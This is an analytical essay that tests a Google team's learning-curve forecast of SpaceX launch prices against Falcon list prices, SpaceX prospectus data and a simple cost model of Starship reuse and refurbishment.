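Google's choice follows from how the team plotted its data. The chart shows the lowest price SpaceX had achieved with each successive category of rocket, and the price drops sharply with Falcon 9 and again with Falcon Heavy. Falcon Heavy is the last rocket on the chart because SpaceX has not yet put a newer one into commercial service.

SpaceX has little competition, so the price of a Falcon 9 partly reflects what customers will pay. At a 75% margin, the highest estimate for the company, a price of $3,600 per kilogram would mean a cost of $900. SpaceX may have continued to lower its costs through experience since 2018 and kept the savings. A chart that compares each new rocket with the last partly avoids this problem, because a company that wants customers for a much larger rocket has a reason to price it lower.

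The team uses new rockets to choose the price but total mass launched to project it, and these methods conflict. If launches get cheaper as SpaceX gains experience with all its rockets, the 7,000 tonnes launched since 2018 should already have lowered the price. If launches get cheaper only when a new rocket arrives, the formula shouldn't use cumulative mass, and there is no reason to expect the price to reach $200 at 370,000 tonnes in particular.

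Falcon Heavy is also an odd choice to represent SpaceX's prices. It had flown 11 times by March 2026, compared with about 620 flights for the Falcon 9, which costs more per kilogram. SpaceX did offer the $1,800 price, but few customers had a payload that could take advantage of it.

Forecasts of this kind normally start from the present. *Wright meets Markowitz* models a technology's future cost using its current cost, current cumulative production, learning exponent, additional production, and a random shock that accounts for how real costs scatter around the curve. The shock would matter a great deal here, because at a 20% learning rate a starting price 10% higher adds about a third to the mass required. A forecast of this type would give a range of tonnages with a probability attached to each, whereas Google's paper gives a single central figure.

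Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call a SpaceX launch price of $200 by the mid-2030s plausible under reasonable assumptions about reuse and launched mass, and they list regulation, new competitors and unforeseen technical problems as sources of uncertainty. Their separate estimate of Starship's launch cost does not depend on the learning curve. The curve supports the claim that prices could fall a long way if SpaceX launches much more, but it gives much weaker support to any particular number of launches.

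### Experience, size and the passage of time

Even with an agreed starting point, there would be a more basic doubt about whether experience caused the past price cuts.

The biggest price cut came when SpaceX had very little experience, only two years after it first reached orbit. NASA estimates, in a figure quoted in SpaceX's prospectus, that the first version of the Falcon 9 lowered the launch price to about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010, about 85% below the historical average of $18,500. Much of the fall from Falcon 1's $30,000 to Falcon Heavy's $1,800 therefore happened in one step, when SpaceX replaced a small rocket with a much larger one.

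Larger rockets tend to be cheaper per kilogram, even without any learning from experience. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) models this effect separately from learning. It combines a 20% learning rate, the same as Google's, with an industry-average rule that total cost grows with the 0.66 power of scale. Under that rule, doubling the scale raises the total cost by 58% and lowers the cost per unit by 21%. If the rule held for rockets, going from Falcon Heavy's 64 tonnes to Starship's 200 would cut the cost per kilogram by about a third.

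Google also attributes Falcon Heavy's low price to the better economics of a heavier launch. But its learning rate combines the gains from size with the gains from experience. By the time SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes, it had gone from a rocket for small satellites to one that can lift 64 tonnes. In Google's scenario, capacity increases once more, to 200 tonnes, then stays the same for 1,800 flights. After the first few of those flights, all the remaining savings would have to come from reuse, cheaper manufacturing and competition. If part of the historical 20% learning rate came from size, the rate for the rest of the curve should be lower, and the table of learning rates shows the effect of lowering it by even two percentage points.

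The lunar propellant study also provides a check on the timing. It calculates how fast launches would have to grow for the cost to fall to $30 per kilogram in 30 years, starting from 31 Falcon 9 flights in 2021 and treating each as fully loaded. The mass launched would have to grow 24% a year, reaching 436,000 tonnes a year by the end, or eight flights a day of a Starship carrying 150 tonnes. On this path, cumulative mass would pass Google's 370,000 tonnes only after about 22 years, in the early 2040s. The study describes both its launch rate and its cost as optimistic, and Google's scenario needs the mass to grow considerably faster than that.

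Launch prices before SpaceX show that experience alone does not always make launches cheaper. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), the price fell from $895,000 per kilogram for the American Vanguard rocket in 1957 to $5,200 for the heaviest rockets in 1969, in 2018 dollars. Had that trend continued, the price would have reached $400 to $600 per kilogram by the 1980s. Instead, the average stayed at about $18,500 until around 2010.

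The world launched 16,200 tonnes between 1990 and 2010. Although 65% of that came back to Earth with the Space Shuttle, the remaining 5,700 tonnes are still 14 times what SpaceX had launched when it introduced Falcon Heavy. SpaceX blames the long stagnation on risk aversion and "economically perverse cost structures". If that is right, experience makes launches cheaper only when companies have a reason to cut costs and pass the savings on. A rocket company with few competitors has a reason to cut its costs, but not necessarily to lower its prices.

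Some of what looks like learning may also come from the passage of time. A company can benefit from better computers, materials and electronics regardless of how many rockets it launches. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Wright's law with a rule named after Moore's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. In principle, Wright's law should forecast better because it also uses information about future production. In the study's data, the two methods' errors are highly correlated, so their forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

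A fitted learning rate can be misleading for some of the products in that study. The cost of milk, for example, fell by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures implies that each doubling of milk production cuts the cost by 83%. Most of that reduction must have come from progress that would have happened anyway, rather than from what farmers learned by producing more milk.

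SpaceX's output grew much faster than milk production, so its fitted rate looks normal, but it is still unclear whether its prices fell with the number of launches or with time. Its lowest price fell by about 25% a year between 2008 and 2018. Extending that trend from Falcon Heavy, without considering launches, would have predicted $200 per kilogram around 2025. The trend did not continue, which counts against extrapolating from time alone, but Wright's law applied to the same prices would also have been wrong about 2026.

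Google's projection could still hold despite the change of technology. Both of SpaceX's earlier price cuts came with new rockets, so a curve that runs through them already allows for occasional jumps, and the team acknowledges that Starship would be another. But two jumps are not enough to establish how large the third will be. Starship could reach $200 after a few hundred flights if SpaceX makes reuse work quickly, or remain well above that after thousands if each flight needs expensive repairs.

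Starship's first commercial price will test whether new rockets bring SpaceX back to Google's curve. If they do, and Starship enters service when the company has launched about 10,000 tonnes, the price should be around $640 per kilogram. A price near that level would make Falcon Heavy a better starting point than it looks now. If the first customers pay $1,500 per kilogram, SpaceX would need to launch about 5.2 million more tonnes, on about 26,000 flights, to reach Google's target price at the same learning rate.

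## Whether launch prices have followed the curve

Starship has no commercial price yet, but SpaceX's Falcon rockets have had one for all eight years since the start of Google's curve. When SpaceX prepared to go public in 2026, it also published much of the data needed to check the curve.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of the June prospectus, lists the payload mass the company put into orbit: 1,210 tonnes in 2023, 1,699 in 2024, 2,213 in 2025 and 556 in the first three months of 2026. Subtracting these in turn, latest first, from the total of 7,400 tonnes gives the cumulative mass launched by the end of each year back to 2022. The prospectus has no yearly figures for 2018 to 2021.

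NASA's 2018 estimate of $2,700 per kilogram for the Falcon 9 corresponds to about $62 million for a full load of 23 tonnes. Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites as Falcon 9 Prices Climb* gives list prices of $67 million for 2022, $70 million for 2025 and $74 million for 2026. The table converts these prices to 2025 dollars and compares them with Google's 20% learning curve. The conversion assumes that consumer prices in early 2026 were 3% above their 2025 average.

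| Date | Cumulative launched mass (t) | Price on the curve ($/kg) | Falcon 9 list price ($ million) | Full Falcon 9, 2025 dollars ($/kg) | List price ÷ curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 400 | 1,800 | 62 | 3,450 | 1.9 |
| End of 2022 | 1,720 | 1,130 | 67 | 3,200 | 2.8 |
| End of 2023 | 2,930 | 950 | – | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 4,630 | 820 | – | – | – |
| End of 2025 | 6,840 | 720 | 70 | 3,040 | 4.2 |
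| March 2026 | 7,400 | 700 | 74 | 3,120 | 4.4 |

The price on the curve falls by 61% over the period. The Falcon 9's list price rose by 19%, but fell by about 9% after inflation. Over 4.2 doublings in launched mass, that drop is a learning rate of 2.3%, compared with the curve's 20%. The Falcon 9 was already well above the curve in 2018, because the curve starts from the cheaper Falcon Heavy, but the gap has more than doubled since.

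Using an independent count of the mass launched would barely change the curve's price. *Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 2,712 tonnes of American payloads for 2025, 23% more than SpaceX says it launched. Some of those payloads flew on other companies' rockets, and the two counts may use different weights for the same satellites. But even if SpaceX's cumulative total were 23% higher, the curve's price for March 2026 would drop by 6%, to about $660.

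### Falcon Heavy and shared flights

The curve starts with Falcon Heavy's price, so Falcon Heavy is the natural rocket to compare with it. The investment newsletter LongYield puts the rocket's list price at over $150 million, or at least $2,340 per kilogram for a full load of 64 tonnes, which is more than three times the price on the curve.

It is also far more than the $90 million implied by the 2018 figure of $1,400 per kilogram. Ordinary price increases are unlikely to explain the difference. The lower price was more probably for a flight on which SpaceX recovered the boosters, whereas lifting 64 tonnes uses up the fuel they need to land. If so, Google's starting price divides the price of the cheaper flight by the capacity of the more expensive one. Starting the curve at $2,340 instead of $1,800 would raise its price for March 2026 to about $910 per kilogram, still less than a third of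 the Falcon 9's.

Small customers have done worse. When SpaceX began selling places on shared flights in 2019, it charged $1 million for 200 kg, or $5,000 per kilogram. The current rate of $7,000 per kilogram is 40% higher, and still somewhat higher after adjusting for inflation.

None of these prices has come close to following the curve. New Space Economy, a site that covers the space industry, also finds that the Falcon 9's posted price has risen since 2011.

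### What customers pay when the rocket is not full

The prices above for whole rockets assume a full load. A customer who buys an entire flight pays the same however much is on board. If a Starship flight sold for $40 million, a full load of 200 tonnes would cost $200 per kilogram, but a half load would cost $400 per kilogram. The launched power price of a Starlink v2 mini would also double, from $810 to $1,620 per kilowatt-year.

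Falcon flights for outside customers carry much less than the rocket's maximum. The table shows the mass SpaceX reports for each group divided by the number of Falcon launches.

| Year | Customer launches | Customer payloads (t) | Tonnes per customer launch | SpaceX's own launches | SpaceX's own payloads (t) | Tonnes per own launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 205 | 6.2 | 63 | 1,005 | 16.0 |
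| 2024 | 45 | 282 | 6.3 | 89 | 1,418 | 15.9 |
| 2025 | 43 | 312 | 7.3 | 122 | 1,901 | 15.6 |

High orbits and bulky payloads limit what a rocket can carry, so a load of 7 tonnes does not mean that two-thirds of the rocket was empty. The customer still pays for the flight, and SpaceX's revenue gives a rough estimate of the resulting price per kilogram.

In 2025 SpaceX earned about $2.57 billion from launch services, which works out to about $8,200 per kilogram for 312 tonnes of payload. That is more than eleven times the price on the curve. The real average may be higher, because the 312 tonnes probably include some government payloads whose revenue SpaceX reports in a separate category. The same calculation for 2024 gives $9,200. The price per kilogram fell 10% because each customer flight carried more; SpaceX says its average price per launch stayed roughly flat.

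SpaceX's Starlink flights are a better guide for an orbital data center, which would also consist of many identical satellites that an operator could pack tightly. At 15.6 tonnes a flight, the 2026 list price comes to about $4,700 per kilogram. Google's figure for the current price, $3,600, lies between this and the $3,200 for a full Falcon 9. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, also cautions that differences in rocket size can hide more important differences in design and place of manufacture.

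### What a launch costs SpaceX

SpaceX's launch costs appear to have fallen between 2024 and 2025 without a matching fall in prices. Revenue in its Space segment, which sells launches and spacecraft services, rose from $3.80 billion to $4.09 billion, while direct costs fell from $1.54 billion to $1.35 billion. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, therefore rose from 59% to 67%. SpaceX attributes most of the saving to greater reuse of its Falcon rockets, which cut depreciation by $240 million. The average price per launch hardly changed, so customers received little of the saving.

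The 67% is fairly close to 75%, the highest estimate of SpaceX's margin that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite. Despite that margin, the Space segment made an operating loss of $657 million in 2025, a year in which SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on developing Starship. Falcon's high margins are helping to pay for Starship, which is supposed to make launches cheap.

SpaceX does not disclose what a Falcon 9 flight costs. Dividing the segment's direct costs for 2025 by the 43 customer launches gives $31 million, which is probably too high for an ordinary flight because the total also covers development work for the government and Dragon, SpaceX's capsule for crew and cargo. Outside estimates are lower. LongYield puts the marginal cost, the extra cost of flying one more time, at under $28 million with a well-used booster, and Developments Today gives about $15 million. The table gives these figures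 per kilogram, first for a full rocket and then for the average load on SpaceX's own flights.

| Basis | Cost per flight ($ million) | $/kg at 23 t | $/kg at 15.6 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's direct costs per customer launch, 2025 | 31 | 1,370 | 2,020 |
| LongYield, upper limit | 28 | 1,220 | 1,790 |
| Developments Today | 15 | 650 | 960 |

ARK Invest, an American investment firm, has estimated SpaceX's launches at about $1,000 per kilogram. That figure makes sense only as SpaceX's own cost, because it is less than half the lowest price per kilogram that SpaceX lists. It fits the low end of the table, where a $15 million flight carries a normal load of Starlink satellites. *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*, an anonymous analysis, puts SpaceX's marginal cost at $629 per kilogram, compared with customer prices of $2,500 to $7,000.

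The lowest of these estimates are close to the $700 on Google's curve, but they do not show that SpaceX's costs, unlike its prices, have followed the curve, because the curve started from a price rather than a cost. If SpaceX's margin on Falcon Heavy in 2018 was 50%, its cost was $900 per kilogram, and a 20% learning rate would have reduced that to about $350 by now. Checking whether costs have followed the curve would require comparable cost figures for 2018 and 2026, and SpaceX has published neither. Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, an analysis of the launch business by the consultancy Analysys Mason, also conclude that the prospectus leaves key questions about the cost structure unresolved.

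### Most of the cargo never had a price

SpaceX's own satellites made up 84% of the mass it launched from 2023 to 2025. The company records no revenue when it launches a Starlink satellite. It adds the launch cost to the satellite's value in its accounts and writes that cost off over the following years.

The number of launches SpaceX sells has stayed roughly flat. Customers bought 45 Falcon launches in 2024 and 43 in 2025, while SpaceX's launches for itself rose from 89 to 122. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that only 10 of SpaceX's 38 launches in the second quarter of 2026 were for outside customers.

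Most of the experience SpaceX has gained since 2023 comes from flights on which it was its own customer. It benefits from cheaper Starlink launches whether or not it lowers prices for other customers.

This arrangement can also make launches look cheaper than they are. Live in the Future, a technology blog, points out that dividing the Space segment's $4.1 billion of revenue by about 170 launches gives $24 million per launch, a third of the list price. The calculation spreads customers' payments over more than 120 flights they did not buy. Repeating it each year as Starlink launches multiplied would show a falling apparent price even if every customer paid the same as before.

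Competition would normally push the price toward the cost, but SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's payload mass each year since 2023. Developments Today lists Rocket Lab's Neutron, a smaller rocket than the Falcon 9, at about $55 million a flight. That would put little pressure on SpaceX, which may spend $15 million to $31 million a flight. Kasaboski and colleagues think the barriers to competition are rising.

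### Has the curve failed, or have customers not seen the savings?

The prices customers pay for launches have not followed the curve so far. SpaceX has gone through 43% of the doublings in Google's projection, but the price of its main rocket has fallen only 9% in real terms. At a learning rate of 2.3%, getting from $3,120 to $200 per kilogram would take more than a hundred further doublings, so the price would never reach $200 without a new rocket or new competitors.

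The economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli found that the average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload, according to the University of Cambridge. That is almost exactly Google's rate, but their data cover the world's rockets and go back to 1960. The average fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to $3,841 in 2024, according to Live in the Future. A world average can fall because customers move from expensive rockets to the Falcon 9, even if the Falcon 9 itself gets no cheaper.

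The study's 21% rate also applies to each doubling of the payload launched by the whole world, while the 20% rate applies to each doubling of SpaceX's own total. By McDowell's count, the world has launched about 45,800 tonnes of payload, including the Space Shuttles themselves, so its next doubling would take six times as much payload as SpaceX's. The worldwide rate therefore does not support a 20% rate for SpaceX.

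The more favorable reading is that SpaceX's costs have kept falling with experience but it has not passed the savings on to customers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues lean toward this view. They write that they are trying to predict what "the underlying economics could theoretically support", not the actual future price, and they regard the price of a newly introduced rocket as a better sign of those economics than later prices. They also expect SpaceX's margins to shrink as companies such as Blue Origin enter the market.

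SpaceX's accounts give some support to the learning curve. Direct costs per customer launch fell from $34 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2025, or about 11% after inflation, while cumulative launched mass grew by 48%. This implies a learning rate of about 18%, which is close to the curve's rate, but the measure is not very reliable. Direct costs per customer launch were $25 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $40 million in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX flew only seven customer launches and so spread its overheads over fewer flights. Because the measure can rise by 60% between two quarters, two years of data are not enough to establish an 11% trend.

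A Falcon 9's cost can also fall only so far. SpaceX has reflown one booster 34 times, and LongYield puts the cost of refurbishing a booster at roughly $250,000, so further savings on the booster matter little. Every flight still needs a new upper stage. Falcon's costs could have followed the curve while reuse was spreading through the fleet and still level off before Starship replaces it.

Even strong competition might not bring today's price down to the curve. If a Falcon 9 flight costs SpaceX $31 million and rivals forced it to accept a 20% margin, the price would fall to $39 million, or about $1,700 per kilogram with a full load. At the lower cost estimate of $15 million, the price would be about $815 per kilogram. Only the lower estimate brings the price near the $700 on the curve, and that estimate leaves out much of what a company has to recover in the long run, such as the cost of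 factories and staff.

If the favorable reading is correct, prices will probably fall in steps, when a competitor arrives or when SpaceX needs more customers to fill a larger rocket. The timing would depend on how soon a company such as Blue Origin can offer enough launches to take business from SpaceX, and no one can predict that from SpaceX's own tonnage. SpaceX would not have to wait for prices to fall before launching its own AI satellites, because it can launch them at cost, while Google would have to pay whatever SpaceX charges.

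## What a Starship flight would have to cost

In Google's paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimate launch costs without using a learning curve. They added up what one flight would cost SpaceX, based on the company's plans for Starship V4, including its size, payload, number of engines and reuse targets. If SpaceX threw the whole rocket away each time, the launch cost would be about $460 per kilogram. Flying every part ten times would bring the cost down to $60 or less, and flying every part 100 times, which is SpaceX's target, would bring it to $15 or less. Reuse could not bring the cost below about $8, because every flight needs fuel.

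The estimate assumes 200 tonnes of cargo per flight, so $1 per kilogram equals $200,000 per flight. The last column below shows what a customer would pay if SpaceX kept a margin of 75%.

| Google's scenario | Launch cost ($/kg) | Cost per 200-tonne flight ($ million) | Price at a 75% margin ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 460 | 92 | 1,840 |
| 10 uses of every part | 60 | 12 | 240 |
| 100 uses, refurbishment at 15% of construction cost | 38 | 7.6 | 150 |
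| 100 uses, refurbishment at 1% | 15 | 3 | 60 |
| Fuel alone | 8 | 1.6 | – |

At $200 per kilogram, a full Starship flight would sell for $40 million. To earn a 75% margin, SpaceX would have to keep the cost of the flight to $10 million. With ten uses per vehicle, a flight would cost $12 million, which is slightly too much for that margin but low enough for a 70% margin.

This calculation depends on how many times SpaceX can fly each rocket, how much repair the rocket needs between flights and how much it carries. It does not use cumulative launched mass, so it does not support the figure of 1,800 launches, but it also does not require choosing where to start the learning curve.

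### Rebuilding Google's figures

A simple model with three terms comes close to most of the team's results:

cost per flight = construction cost ÷ uses + refurbishment + propellant

Google estimates that refurbishment, the inspection and repair between flights, costs about 1% as much as building the vehicle, a figure it extrapolates from the Falcon 9. A rocket that flies once needs no refurbishment, so subtracting $1.6 million of propellant from the $92 million flight cost leaves about $90 million for construction. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives the same figure for building a Starship.

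With these inputs, the model gives:

10 uses: $9.0 million + $0.9 million + $1.6 million = $11.5 million, or $58 per kilogram

100 uses: $0.9 million + $0.9 million + $1.6 million = $3.4 million, or $17 per kilogram

Both are within a few dollars of Google's figures. The model and the paper part ways when refurbishment rises to 15%:

100 uses: $0.9 million + $13.6 million + $1.6 million = $16.1 million, or $80 per kilogram

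Google's figure for this case is $38, less than half as much, and the paper does not show the calculation behind it. The team may have applied the percentage to only part of the rocket. If refurbishment is calculated as a percentage of about $34 million instead of the full $90 million, the model gives $14 per kilogram at 1% and $38 at 15%, which fits both published numbers. The $34 million could represent one of the two stages, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

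The gap determines whether Starship could meet the $200 target despite expensive refurbishment. At a 75% margin, Google's cost of $38 per kilogram gives a price of about $150, while the simple model's $80 gives $320. Under the simple model, meeting the target would require refurbishment to cost no more than about 8% of construction, or $7.5 million a flight, even for a rocket that flies 100 times.

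Google's inputs also include failure rates from the Falcon 9, which the three-term model omits. If one flight in 100 destroyed the vehicle, rockets built for 100 flights would average 63, and the cost would rise from $17 to about $20 per kilogram. If one flight in ten destroyed the vehicle, the average would be about ten flights, even if the rockets were built to last longer, and the cost would return to $58 per kilogram.

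Google's fuel estimate of $1.6 million per flight looks solid. Google assumes prices of $200 a tonne for liquid oxygen and up to $700 a tonne for liquid methane. Starship's engines burn roughly 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of methane, so $1.6 million buys about 5,200 tonnes of propellant, about the right amount for a rocket of this size. The Next Web reports that SpaceX is aiming for $10 to $100 per kilogram, which is ambitious given that fuel bill. At $10, a flight carrying 200 tonnes would cost $2 million, leaving $0.4 million after fuel for the rocket and its repairs. Even if a $90 million rocket flew 100 times, it would cost $0.9 million per flight, more than twice that amount.

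### Costs outside the model

The three terms exclude what SpaceX has already spent developing Starship and the running costs of its factories, launch pads and staff.

The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion* puts the cost of developing Starship at over $15 billion. Spread over the 1,840 flights of the learning curve, $15 billion comes to about $8 million a flight, or $41 per kilogram, without interest. That is almost as much as the per-flight cost of building a rocket that flies ten times. SpaceX has to recover this money, so some of a 75% margin over the cost of a flight would pay for Starship's development rather than be profit.

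Even if investors treat the development spending as sunk and leave it out of launch prices, those prices still have to cover wages and launch pads. SpaceX has to pay for these every year, so their cost per flight depends on how often Starship flies.

### Starship as it stands

Google's estimate is based on a rocket that SpaceX has not yet flown. The current version, V3, first flew in May 2026, and The Space Review describes it as the version SpaceX intends to put into service. V3's payload target of 100 tonnes is nearly three times the 35 tonnes that Fortune (2026) gives for V2, but half the 200 tonnes planned for V4.

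Starship reached orbit for the first time on its 14th test flight, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 next-generation Starlink satellites (Bilén, *Starship’s first orbital flight put heat shield to the test*, 2026). The 15th flight, on 13 November, carried another 26 (EconoTimes, *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*, 2026).

SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages on that flight with the mechanical arms of its launch tower. The booster had a low-fuel alarm and came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls Ship, returned 22.5 hours after liftoff and was caught. Wall (2026) reports in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that this was SpaceX's first attempt to catch a Ship. The company had already caught three boosters, all before V3 entered testing, and had twice reflown a booster.

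| Input | Google's estimate | Record by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | V4 | V3 |
| Payload | 200 t | 26 satellites, perhaps 50 t |
| Uses of each booster | 10 to 100 | 2 at most |
| Uses of each upper stage | 10 to 100 | 1; SpaceX has recovered one at the tower |
| Refurbishment | 1% of construction cost, or 15% as a test | Cost unknown; Musk expects a few weeks' work on the recovered Ship |
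| Price per kilogram | Under $250 with 10 uses | None published |

New Space Economy finds no verified Starship cost per kilogram in SpaceX's filings. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists failure or delay in reaching Starship's planned launch rate and reusability first among the company's key risks. It says this would hurt the company's plans, including orbital AI computing.

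### The cost with a smaller payload

Payload mass affects the cost per kilogram as much as any change SpaceX makes to the rocket. The 50 tonnes in the table is an estimate, at about 2 tonnes for each of the 26 satellites. The figure is for a test flight, on which SpaceX may have chosen to carry less than V3 can lift.

The next table applies the three-term model to that load and to the targets for V3 and V4. It assumes the same $90 million construction cost and $1.6 million of propellant in all three cases, although a bigger rocket would probably cost more to build and burn more propellant.

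| Uses of each vehicle | Refurbishment | Cost at 200 t ($/kg) | Cost at 100 t ($/kg) | Cost at 50 t ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 460 | 920 | 1,840 |
| 2 | 1% | 240 | 480 | 950 |
| 10 | 1% | 58 | 115 | 230 |
| 10 | 15% | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| 100 | 1% | 17 | 34 | 68 |
| 100 | 15% | 80 | 160 | 320 |

These are costs to SpaceX. With ten uses, a V3 carrying its full 100 tonnes costs $115 per kilogram. At a 75% margin, the price would be $460 per kilogram.

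With refurbishment at 1%, how many times would each vehicle have to fly before SpaceX could sell launches at $200 per kilogram?

| Payload (t) | Price of a full flight at $200/kg ($ million) | Uses needed at a 75% margin | Uses needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 36 | 12 |
| 50 | 10 | Impossible | 36 |

The 50-tonne case is impossible at the higher margin because SpaceX could spend only $2.5 million on each flight, and propellant and refurbishment alone cost that much. A dozen uses would be enough for V4. That seems plausible for Starship's booster, since SpaceX has flown one Falcon 9 booster more than 30 times, but the company has never reused an upper stage.

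Throwing away the upper stage on each flight would be enough to ruin the economics. Suppose the stage accounts for $30 million of the $90 million, and SpaceX uses the booster ten times. Each flight then costs about $38 million. That is $190 per kilogram with 200 tonnes on board, which leaves almost no margin at a price of $200, and $380 per kilogram with 100 tonnes.

How much Starship can carry also depends on its destination. In November it flew at an altitude of about 275 km, but Google wants its satellites in a near-polar orbit at 650 km, and any rocket can carry less to that orbit. The satellites could climb part of the way with their own engines, but those engines and their propellant add mass.

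### Whether the heat shield can take it

Google's 1% for refurbishment comes from the Falcon 9, whose upper stage never returns. Its booster separates early and falls back at a modest speed. Starship's upper stage returns from orbit at about 27,000 km/h and has to lose more than 99% of its kinetic energy to friction with the atmosphere, according to the Chinese technology writer 梦晨 (2026), in *马斯克爬上星舰找bug*. About 18,000 ceramic tiles protect the side facing the airflow, which gets hotter than 1,500 °C.

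If SpaceX spent the whole 1%, or $900,000, on those tiles, it would have $50 per tile per flight and nothing left for the booster's 33 engines. If it spent the money on labor instead, at an assumed $4,000 a week per worker, it could pay about 75 people for three weeks, with nothing left for parts. At 15%, it could pay about 1,100 people for three weeks.

Musk inspected the recovered vehicle, Ship 42, soon after it landed. He said that the heat shield looked great overall, the engines were in very good condition and the ship would probably need only a few weeks of refurbishment before it could fly again. His assessment of the ship's condition is encouraging, but he gave no cost, and a few weeks of work could cost more or less than Google's 1%, depending on how many people do it. His goal is a ship that can fly again with no refurbishment, like an airliner.

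SpaceX had also improved Ship 42's heat shield. It added mechanical fasteners where tiles were most likely to fall off, redesigned the gaps between tiles to keep hot gas out, and fitted curved tiles at the nose and the front edges of the flaps. Engineers checked the shield before bringing the ship home, using cameras on three of the 26 satellites it had released and telescopes on the ground.

Some specialists doubt that tiles will ever be good enough. *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that after the July flight, Dan Rasky, who studied heat shield materials at NASA for nearly four decades, called Starship's system "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability". He and two other spaceflight experts had examined pictures of the vehicle. Their criticism came before the autumn flights, but the successful return in November doesn't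 refute it, because Rasky's objection is about how soon a ship can fly again.

The cost per kilogram depends less on how quickly a Starship is repaired than on how much the repairs cost. A ship that needed a month of repairs after every flight could still fly ten times in a year, which is enough to reach Google's $60 per kilogram if the repairs are cheap. Slow repairs would mainly force SpaceX to build more ships to keep up the same number of launches.

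### The Space Shuttle's example

NASA designed the Space Shuttle to make spaceflight cheap through reuse. One orbiter, Discovery, made 39 flights, almost four times as many as Google's ten-use case requires. But refurbishment cost so much that reuse never produced the expected savings.

The Space Shuttle orbiter had more than 24,000 tiles, almost all with different shapes. 梦晨 writes that at least hundreds of engineers spent months after each landing inspecting, repairing and replacing them, and that this work could cost more than building an expendable rocket. In the three-term model, that is a refurbishment rate of around 100%, so the number of flights hardly affects the cost per flight. A Starship with that rate would cost over $460 per kilogram when carrying 200 tonnes, no less than if it were discarded after one flight.

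SpaceX has reasons to expect a better result than NASA had with the Shuttle. Most of Starship's tiles are standard hexagons, so workers can replace one from stock instead of making it to measure. The hull is stainless steel, which withstands far more heat than the Shuttle's aluminum, and a Starship can lose a few tiles and still land safely. SpaceX can therefore service Starship less thoroughly between flights than NASA could service the Shuttle, which was fragile and carried astronauts.

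But even a great improvement on the Shuttle might not bring the cost of work between flights down to 1% of construction. If 500 people worked on a Starship for three months after each flight, at the same $4,000 per person per week, the labor would cost about $26 million, or 29% of construction. SpaceX would have to cut that by a factor of almost 30 to match Google's assumption, and by a factor of about 3.5 to reach 8%, the most that a 75% margin allows.

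The first evidence will come when SpaceX flies a recovered upper stage again. A second flight of Ship 42 would provide some information about repairs, and ten flights of one ship with most of its original tiles would nearly settle the question.

### Other estimates of a Starship flight

*Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026) reports that Tim Farrar, a satellite market analyst, told clients a launch could cost as much as $100 million if SpaceX does not achieve full reuse. That is $1,000 per kilogram with 100 tonnes on board. In his view, this may not be much below the cost of a Falcon 9, and even the 100 tonnes is not assured. His upper limit is close to the $920 per kilogram that the three-term model gives for V3 with no reuse, so Farrar and Google roughly agree on what the rocket costs but differ on how many times SpaceX will be able to use it.

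NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024), a study of what solar power satellites would cost, assumes $100 million for a Starship launch, less a 15% discount for buying in bulk, or $85 million. Its payload figure comes from a guide for customers that SpaceX published in 2020, and its totals imply about 100 tonnes a flight. That works out to $850 per kilogram, more than four times Google's target.

Yet NASA also assumes that SpaceX can fly each rocket 100 times, except those that carry cargo all the way to geostationary orbit, which never come back. For the same number of flights, Google calculates a cost of $15 per kilogram. NASA's figure is 57 times as high, and its smaller payload explains only a factor of two.

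The rest comes from how NASA made its estimate. It estimated what SpaceX would charge from what SpaceX had charged before, rather than adding up the cost of steel, engines and fuel. Its stated basis is a Falcon Heavy price of $1,500 per kilogram and a 36% fall in launch costs between 2013 and 2022. Taking 36% off $1,500 gives $960 per kilogram, or $96 million for 100 tonnes, which is probably where the $100 million came from.

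The assumed launch price has a large effect on the cost of a solar power satellite. For the smaller of the study's two designs, NASA needs 59 cargo flights, each with 12 refueling flights, or 767 launches in all. At $85 million each, the launches account for $65 billion of the $79 billion cost of assembling the system. At $200 per kilogram, they would cost $15 billion.

If SpaceX could fly a Starship 100 times for $3.4 million a flight, NASA's price of $85 million would give it a margin of 96%. No one has estimated its margin that high, so either NASA's price is too high or 100 uses would save much less than Google expects. SpaceX could also close part of the gap between the two figures by charging more, since a customer who now pays over $3,000 per kilogram for a full Falcon 9 would be glad to pay $850.

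## What flying 180 Starships a year would take

At 200 tonnes each, 180 flights a year would lift 36,000 tonnes. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025, about a sixteenth of that, and its pace in the first quarter of 2026 was no faster. The world launched no more than about 2,800 tonnes in 2025, if SpaceX is right that its share was above 80%. By McDowell's count, 36,000 tonnes is almost four-fifths of all the payload ever put into orbit.

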